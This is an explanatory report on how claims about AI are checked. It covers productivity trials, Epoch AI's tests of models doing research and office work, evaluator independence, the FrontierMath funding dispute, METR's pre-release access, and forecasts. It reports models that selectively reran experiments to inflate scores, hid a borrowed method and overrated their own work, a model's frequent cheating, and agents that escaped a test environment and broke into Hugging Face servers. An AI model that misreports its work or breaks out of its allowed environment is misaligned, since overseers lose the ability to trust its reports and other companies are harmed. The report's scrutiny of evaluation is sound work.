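The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is its most useful result, because many claims about productivity come from asking people how much time they saved. The slowdown is harder to generalise, because these developers already knew their code very well, which left less for an AI to add, and they used the tools of early 2025. Critics who quoted the 19% as proof that AI slows programmers down claimed more than the trial showed.

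METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Dubach, a blogger, summarises the follow-up, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

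In February 2026, METR (2026) said these data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have attracted different people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long they spent on each task.

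A trial can miss a real benefit if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If she refuses to risk doing the first five by hand and submits only the others, the trial will find no saving. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

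In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) complains that social media posts presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The number comes from METR's data, but it applies only to the returning developers, and its interval includes a slowdown. The posts also left out METR's warning that the data were unreliable.

### From more code to more software

A trial that times single tasks cannot show whether customers get more software. In a 2026 study, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with finished releases. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

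The two figures are compatible if writing code is only part of the work. People also have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. Suppose writing code takes a share s of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a 180% increase. If nothing else changes, the number of releases is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36, so developers who spent a little over a third of their time writing code would see about the 30% increase the study found. This is only an illustration, because 180% was the largest increase and extra coding activity is not the same as faster coding.

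When a company announces how much of its code AI writes, it is describing activity, but its customers care more about what it releases. Counting releases is imperfect too, because one release can contain a single fix or a year of new features, and the count would miss an improvement in quality. Downloads also depend on demand, and people do not need three times as many apps just because programmers can write them faster.

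### Can AI do research?

If AI could do AI research by itself, it might speed up its own development, so companies and investors pay close attention to claims about this ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In the human method, called SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

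Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's improvement over the starting point. But Sol's method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from a trick outside the task. When Epoch compared results after similar training times and removed that part, the figure fell to 15%. Sol's method also seemed to copy earlier work that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5 found no useful improvement.

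Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which made lucky scores look like progress. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned these runs only briefly, and Sol's left them out. The same kind of selection inflated scores on Chatbot Arena. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of having an AI do the work.

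Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not report that it had used an existing method. The evidence was in its log, which showed that it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but stopped after several failed experiments. Even these models fell short of the original result, so the models had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with ideas.

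The test has an important weakness as a comparison with people, because SDPO is a published success and many human projects fail and never become papers. If Epoch gave 20 research teams the same task and computing budget, most might fail too. The test does show that these models could not reliably produce such an advance on request, though it covered only one method. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast, and they plan to repeat the test.

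AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed them rejected both results. The article points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with answers a computer can check. Good scores on those tasks led some people to think fully automated research was close.

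### Epoch's own office work

Epoch AI also tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It chose these because ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The models had to gather background information and use tools, as an employee would, and people graded the results. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each.

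In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A customer choosing by the index would have missed this difference.

None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The 82% average is the share of the grader's requirements that the work met, and a report can meet most of them and still miss the main finding, as the models' reports often did. The models also reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor.

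Epoch's staff were judging possible replacements for themselves, and they may have applied a stricter standard than a typical office would. But they knew the work better than an outside grader would, and they had no product to sell. Employers might save money by having the models grade the work, but in Epoch's tests the models rated their own output above better work by people.

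## Who gets to check, and how independent are they?

An outside checker needs access to the system or its output, enough computing power, expertise in the subject, freedom to publish, and an income that does not depend on the result. Few people have all five. Those who test models before release usually get access from the company they are checking, which can attach conditions.

### Five kinds of checker

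| Example | Access | Computing power | Expertise | Freedom to publish | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic: Kevin Buzzard, Imperial College London | Published proofs and code | Limited | Number theory and Lean | Full, for published work | University salary |
| Volunteer: KoishiChan, Erdős Problems forum | Published proofs | Needs little | Finding old solutions | Full | None from checking |
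| Non-profit evaluator: METR | Some unreleased models | Partly free from AI companies | Testing AI systems | Varies by agreement | Donations |
| Commercial tester: Schellman | Whatever the client provides | Depends on the contract | Security and internal controls | Depends on the contract | Fees from clients |
| Government institute: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Some unreleased models, often with safeguards removed | Public funds | AI and national security | Unclear | Public funds |

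Volunteers and academics have the most freedom, but they can check only what a company makes available. KoishiChan cannot look for an earlier solution until somebody posts a proof. Academics can also have ties to companies. Tim Gowers, for example, gets free early access to models from OpenAI.

Commercial testers have the most obvious conflict of interest because the company being tested may be paying them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about firms that judge controls they helped design, and about testers who may agree to examine so little that customers mistake a narrow report for approval of the whole system. The conflicts she describes are real, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

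METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Donors fund it instead, and in August 2026 its *Updates* page reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Donors can also prefer certain results. One who gives because they fear powerful AI, for example, might be disappointed by a report that a model is weak.

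A government institute does not need fees or donations, but it may still need AI companies' goodwill. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. That role is hard to combine with being the companies' strictest examiner, especially if they can stop cooperating.

### When a check needs a bigger computer

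Buzzard had the expertise to examine Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but he could not compile it until the company lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, about 30 times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop.

The loan is no reason to doubt the result. A company could in theory tamper with a machine it controls, but anyone with a similar machine could expose this by compiling the same code. Xena, Buzzard's blog, advises readers with a huge proof to find a friend who has a "beefy machine". The larger problem is that Anthropic chose who got the loan. If companies lend computers only to experts they expect to be friendly, sceptics will have to find their own computers.

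Testing a model can cost even more than compiling a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 Erdős problems and allowed each model $300 per problem, for a maximum of $102,000. ARC Prize estimated that its most expensive o3 run cost $4,560 per task. At that rate, a test of 100 tasks would cost $456,000, which few university departments could spend to check one announcement.

Checkers look for donors or accept free use of the models they test. In July 2026 the funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for computing alone, according to Epoch AI's list of donations. Free credits from a developer also help, but they let the developer decide how large a test its critics can run. A developer could reduce that problem by offering the same credits to every qualified applicant and publishing who received them.

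### Who paid for FrontierMath?

In January 2025 many mathematicians learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult unpublished problems that they had helped to write. Epoch AI had announced its benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%, but still did not mention that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

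In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint posted on the forum LessWrong, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark wrote that most contributors had believed the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. Some might have refused to help an AI company, or asked for different terms, if they had known who was paying.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said that the contract had prevented an earlier disclosure. In a fuller statement, Epoch acknowledged that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI in public, but that nothing in the contract stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It admitted that it should have been more open with them.

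The statement also set out who controlled the problems:

- OpenAI owned all 300 problems it had commissioned.
- Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results.
- Epoch could not share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- For 50 held-out problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

Besiroglu had said that OpenAI had not seen the held-out problems and that they allowed Epoch to verify results independently. But Epoch was still finalising them in January, so it had no finished set for checking the score OpenAI announced in December. OpenAI was also going to see the questions. A company that has them could pay mathematicians to solve them, although that would be slow and expensive.

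Even a properly secret set of 50 problems can detect only a large advantage from the developer having the solutions to the rest. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has. The standard error of that score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250), or 2.7 percentage points. For 50 problems of equal difficulty, it is 6.1 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(2.7² + 6.1²), or 6.7 points. The gap would have to exceed about 13 points to rule out ordinary luck, so the model would have to solve five or fewer of the 50 secret problems.

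According to Besiroglu, OpenAI's verbal promise covered only training on the FrontierMath problems. But a developer can gain an advantage without training on a test, by running several versions of a model on it and announcing the best score, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which can mean comparing versions in this way. OpenAI staff have denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and no public evidence contradicts them.

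Meyer reports that Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful". Marcus was right to ask OpenAI to disclose its arrangements with Epoch, but secrecy about them does not prove his claim that OpenAI deliberately made itself look closer to AGI than it was.

Epoch's later conduct is better evidence of its independence than its apology is. In April 2025 it published a much lower score for the released o3 than OpenAI had announced for the preview. It also promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. But outsiders still cannot repeat Epoch's tests on the problems OpenAI owns unless OpenAI gives them access.

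### How METR gets access before release

METR has no legal power to demand an unreleased model, so it negotiates access with each company. The terms differed considerably between two recent arrangements.

| | Pilot risk assessment, February to March 2026 | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models, their full chains of thought, and private information about how staff used them | The final model, its full chain of thought, and private information |
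| The company's control over publication | Could withhold its private information or leave without public notice, but could not veto the report | Reviewed and approved the report, and could block conclusions that relied on private information |

A company has good reasons to read a report before publication, since the report may contain trade secrets. METR (2026) says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the June review was to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions. It says it changed none of its conclusions, and the published report does describe the model's frequent cheating. But METR warns readers not to treat such an evaluation as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block some conclusions.

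After an earlier OpenAI review, Sato, a METR employee, listed what the published report left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of assurances that OpenAI had given. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves, but they know what kind of evidence is missing.

The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR more editorial freedom. Participants received a draft one week ahead as a courtesy, but they could not veto publication. However, any of them could have left without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so the public would not have known if a fifth company had joined and left.

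METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected the report. It did not press them very hard over what they removed, and it avoided inviting comparisons between them. It also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant. That is good practice, but a checker that didn't need those relationships might have looked for more evidence instead.

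METR has criticised its partners despite these compromises. In May 2026, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In October, METR published weaknesses that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

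METR doesn't have to negotiate with a company if it can download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Three of the 15 model evaluations on its list had no company involvement, and all three were of Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba that anyone could download. But testers who wait until they can download a model can't warn anyone about it before its release.

Giving outsiders early access also takes work. A commenter on an earlier LessWrong post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, explained that Anthropic had found it difficult to support METR because it was rebuilding the software that ran its models and the people responsible on each side kept changing. The commenter suggested that at least one person at METR should have access to any model that ten people at a company can use. Security is another concern. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR used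 to access public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### How governments get access

In the United States, CAISI tests AI models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, because a model that refuses to discuss weapons may still be capable of giving instructions for making them.

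NIST's announcement of the agreements mentions testing in classified environments but no right or duty to publish results. Secrecy is sensible when a report would explain how to misuse a model, but it may also let a company say the government tested its model while readers cannot learn what the tests found.

A wider US review process has the same problem. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to prepare a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, and they finished it by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not say whether it would publish the document. In September a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to release it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They objected to a confidential process that gives the government early access to models under rules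 the public cannot read.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies mainly on companies' cooperation, and its publications are the best available guide to what its agreements allow. In May 2024 it published results for five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could not tell which companies had made them. In 2026 it named Claude Mythos Preview, gave the model's success rates on hacking tests and explained what the tests had not covered. The 2026 results are far more useful for checking an announcement, but they do not show what AISI could publish if a company objected.

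### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 2 October, news sites were reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Some reports said that sensitive material might have reached an outside safety organisation. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives an early version of the story.

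ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what any of the researchers had shared.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to a letter from the three who were fired, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

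Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something a policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who annoy it. An outsider would need the messages, the policy, and examples of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches to judge the two accounts. Neither side had published these when the dispute became public.

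The dispute matters to outside checkers whoever is right, because an evaluator with access to a model still needs staff to explain how the company trained it and what the logs mean. If those staff think an unguarded answer could get them fired, they will say less. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. METR published its criticism of OpenAI's monitoring two weeks later, so the dismissals had not silenced METR. It is much harder to find out whether OpenAI's staff now tell METR less.

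### What the law adds

US law forbids some false claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In September 2024 the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

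The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned the company's claim that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general text, which is little better than guessing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has brought cases over claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. A year later the SEC sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. It alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when human workers completed most of them.

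Both agencies can demand internal documents, which no volunteer or non-profit can do. But they usually act months or years after a claim, and they need a statement specific enough to be proved false. "98% accurate" is specific enough, but OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" would be much harder to challenge, because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence or alignment.

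### Auditors for safety controls

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that receives the reports.

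Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promises are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

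Desai points out that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding firm and give it full access while another hired a lenient one to examine a single control, and both would have kept the promise.

Even a demanding audit of a company's safeguards would not test its claims about what its model can do. Suppose the fictional company Larkmoor hires an auditor, who confirms that the company's software detects and blocks attempts to misuse its model, Larkmoor-3. The audit is good evidence about the software but no evidence about whether Larkmoor-3 outperforms accountants. Likewise, an evaluator could reproduce the model's 84% score on LedgerTest without learning whether anyone at Larkmoor would notice if the model started hacking other companies.

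The two jobs overlap when a safety control depends on a measurement. Under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do, including in cybersecurity and biology, so an auditor may examine whether a company tests for these capabilities properly. But the auditor's reports go to the board committee, and customers may never see them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June, had a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. As a draft, it gives outside checkers no rights, though a law could give them rights that do not depend on a company's goodwill.

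Another voluntary promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The Call sets no deadlines. If each company decides when testing is appropriate, it can keep the promise without letting outsiders test the model it is about to announce.

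## What do boosters and critics argue, and how have their predictions fared?

Since 2016, boosters have mostly expected AI to change jobs and products sooner than it did, while critics and many professional forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks and in mathematics. Each camp can therefore list many of the other's mistakes, but these lists are a poor guide to who will be right next time, partly because the two camps are often answering different questions.

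### Three separate disagreements

People may disagree about whether an AI result is real, whether it generalises, or whether it is good for people. The table applies these questions to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents.

| Disagreement | Question about the break-in | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Did the agents break in without a person directing them? | Complete logs and an outside investigation |
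| Does it generalise? | Could they break into a well-defended network? | Tests on other targets, with active defenders |
| Is it good for people? | Do the benefits of such experiments justify the risk to other companies? | Evidence of benefits and harms, and a judgement about who should bear the risk |

A person can answer yes to any of these questions and no to the others. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction, for example, usually believe the boosters' claims about its abilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that some of the industry's strongest critics believe, as many AI executives do, that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle.

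Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is often more concerned with whether AI is good for people than with what it can do. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), an interview, she says that the internet text companies use to train their models "represents hegemonic views". A model could have the biases she describes and still get a perfect benchmark score or write a correct proof.

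In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) lists other harms, including fake pornography, phishing, surveillance and a recent wave of hacking. He also says that language models are unreliable. Unreliable models can still make hackers more dangerous, because a hacker may need only one success in many attempts, while a customer of an AI accountant needs the right answer every time.

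### Announcements as marketing

Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in September 2026 that the summer's AI news was largely marketing. Their MIT Technology Review column, "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype", appeared in the magazine's Japanese edition as *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (Gebru and Bender, 2026). They describe a repeated pattern in which a company announces a feat, journalists repeat its language, and experts who look more closely find something less impressive.

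They also object to words such as "superintelligence" and "rogue model", because describing software as a being that acts for itself makes the product sound powerful and the company seem less responsible for what happened. According to InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), they cite security experts who attributed the hacking incidents more to OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions than to models acting on their own. They also cite mathematicians who had admired OpenAI's results but later found them less original than they had seemed. Gebru and Bender add that mathematics and programming suit AI companies unusually well, because a computer can check the answers while a model is learning.

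Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to having only the word "vehicle" for both bicycles and nuclear submarines. Someone who reads that "AI" has proved a theorem may trust "AI" to screen job applicants, although the two systems may have little in common.

The argument that OpenAI is responsible for how well its agents were contained is persuasive, because OpenAI chose the test environment. But poor security at OpenAI does not show that the agents lacked skill, since they still had to get into another company's servers.

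The argument about mathematics is weaker. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerned credit and originality, and Lean had already accepted the proof. Two months after the column appeared, Alpöge released the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The pattern Gebru and Bender describe is common, but the next announcement may not fit it.

Other critics think readers should treat a system card as an advertisement, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model needs to attract customers and investors. But a system card can also contain the best evidence against its own main claim. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of attempts, but in only 4.4% without the two bugs behind most of the successes. Anthropic published both numbers, but some commentators repeated only the first.

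### Marcus on the limits of language models

Marcus has argued for years that language models learn statistical patterns and tend to fail on cases unlike those in their training data. He does not think more data and computing power will fix this. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compares language models to the fast, automatic side of human thought, and he compares classical AI, which follows explicit rules, to the slow, deliberate side. He wants researchers to combine the two approaches, though he does not think that alone would be enough.

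AI progress since then has not clearly refuted Marcus. Many of the best mathematical results come from language models that work with Lean, a strict rule-following program. Marcus can call this the kind of combination he recommended. A booster can reply that the language model finds the proof and Lean only checks it.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) also recalls warning in 2023 that generative AI might be a commercial "dud". He reasoned that companies using similar methods and data could not keep a lead, so they would cut prices and struggle to make a profit. He now cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop.

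Marcus was right about competition, since OpenAI no longer has a clear lead. But demand has been enormous, with OpenAI and Anthropic together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Marcus may still be right about profits, because companies can lose money even with that much revenue.

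### Fast progress, slow effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree with boosters that advanced AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect society to change more slowly than boosters do, because people and organisations have to change too. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody improves the trial process.

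Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society. Some critics dislike even that description, including Watters in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk about AI in education.

Kapoor and colleagues also see "a growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to verify and open-ended tasks such as research. Their evidence includes the case studies in which expert reviewers rejected papers written entirely by AI agents. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models, so later results could prove them wrong.

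Their prediction about society is harder to test because they give no date or number. Todd expects much faster change than they do, but he agrees that AI has not yet had a large effect on economic output or employment. AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, which is evidence for faster change. Someone who expects slow effects could make that prediction testable by naming a growth rate that the economy will not exceed before 2030.

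### Why boosters think doubters keep underestimating AI

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he expected too little. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

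Todd blames part of his error on how he read trends. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in four months. Someone who adds two points every four months will expect 12% after 20 months, but if the score doubles every four months, it will reach 64%. Growth has to slow as the score approaches 100%, but by then the cautious forecast is far too low.

The same reasoning can also make people too optimistic. Early in a trend, a score that will level off at 20% can look like one that will reach 90%. Todd admits that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the recent acceleration would last.

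Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, changed his expectations after seeing results in his own field. In September 2025 he reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in a proof he was writing about quantum computing. The model made several wrong suggestions first, and reaching the useful one took about half an hour of discussion. Aaronson wrote that he would have called the idea clever if it had come from a student. A year earlier he had tried similar problems on the models then available and got much worse results.

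Aaronson worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years, so he is not a complete outsider, and one proof is a small sample. But he understood the problem well enough to reject the wrong answers, and he could compare the new model with his own experience of older ones. He has also criticised people who dismiss a language model as "just" a program that predicts the next word. He points out that a person is "just" a collection of neurons, and that this does not tell us what people can do.

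### Predictions with a deadline

A prediction is easiest to judge if it has a specific outcome and a deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions, using AI models to check its verdicts. The table includes several of its cases along with predictions from critics.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
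| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | 2021, or possibly 2026 | Missed as a forecast about the job |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "Autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | End of 2020 | Missed |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep learning is hitting a wall" | None | Impossible to grade |
| Gary Marcus, March 2024 | "No GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5" | End of 2024 | Correct |
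| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Miles Brundage, December 2024 | AI will be able to do eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | Still open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed for the industry as a whole |

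Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He added that AI might need ten years to overtake them, a qualification many people leave out. Marcus quoted the forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) and noted that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. According to AI Forecast Ledger, the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024.

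These numbers show that Hinton gave bad career advice, but not whether AI reads scans better than people do, because radiologists also choose which scans to take, combine the results with a patient's history and advise other doctors. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing.

Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly missed his dates for self-driving cars. In 2016 he expected a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo, however, opened a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so anyone who concluded that year that driverless taxis were impossible was also wrong.

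Todd suggests that when AI company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18. That rule may have worked for the 18 months he studied, but it would have failed for robotaxis. Musk made his 2019 forecast about 20 months before its deadline, so the rule would have allowed up to three times that, or five years. Tesla took more than six years, even if a service with employees in the cars counts.

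Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "essentially all" of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and some companies it works with. Outsiders could not check this without the companies' records, and it was a much narrower claim than most listeners had understood in March.

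Altman's prediction is hard to mark as wrong because he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce. AI Forecast Ledger is right that this did not happen on a large scale in 2025, but a fair grade would depend on the probability Altman had in mind.

### Was deep learning hitting a wall?

Marcus's best-known headline has no deadline and does not define "a wall." Anyone who took it to mean that deep learning was about to stop improving was badly misled. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and GPT-4 four months after that, and by 2026 deep-learning systems were proving famous conjectures.

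Marcus described the essay more narrowly, telling Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling, or using ever more data and computing power, would not lead to AGI. In a follow-up, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he argued that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them, and said he would raise the same concerns again.

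That reading is compatible with nearly everything that has happened since, and is much less surprising than the headline. Marcus can fairly complain about readers who judge the essay by its title, but companies could defend their use of "reasoning" or "superintelligence" in the same way. If companies can be held to what readers will naturally understand by their slogans, so can Marcus.

His list of predictions from March 2024 was much easier to test. He expected seven to ten GPT-4-level models by the end of that year, along with price wars and no reliable cure for hallucinations. He was largely right, although a booster could call o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024, a major advance. Some items, such as "modest profits", were too vague to grade.

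### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has also put money on a prediction. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks in December 2024. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks fall into two groups:

- **Six tasks for ordinary adults or experts:** following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies, learning almost any new video game, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
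- **Four tasks at the limits of human ability:** converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check and, with little or no human help, writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries.

Even if AI manages all six tasks in the first group, Brundage still needs two of the other four. At least one of those two must involve books, screenplays or scientific discoveries, so the outcome may depend on how the judges assess such work. The judges have broad discretion and may count a task that AI could do at a reasonable cost, even if nobody has tried it.

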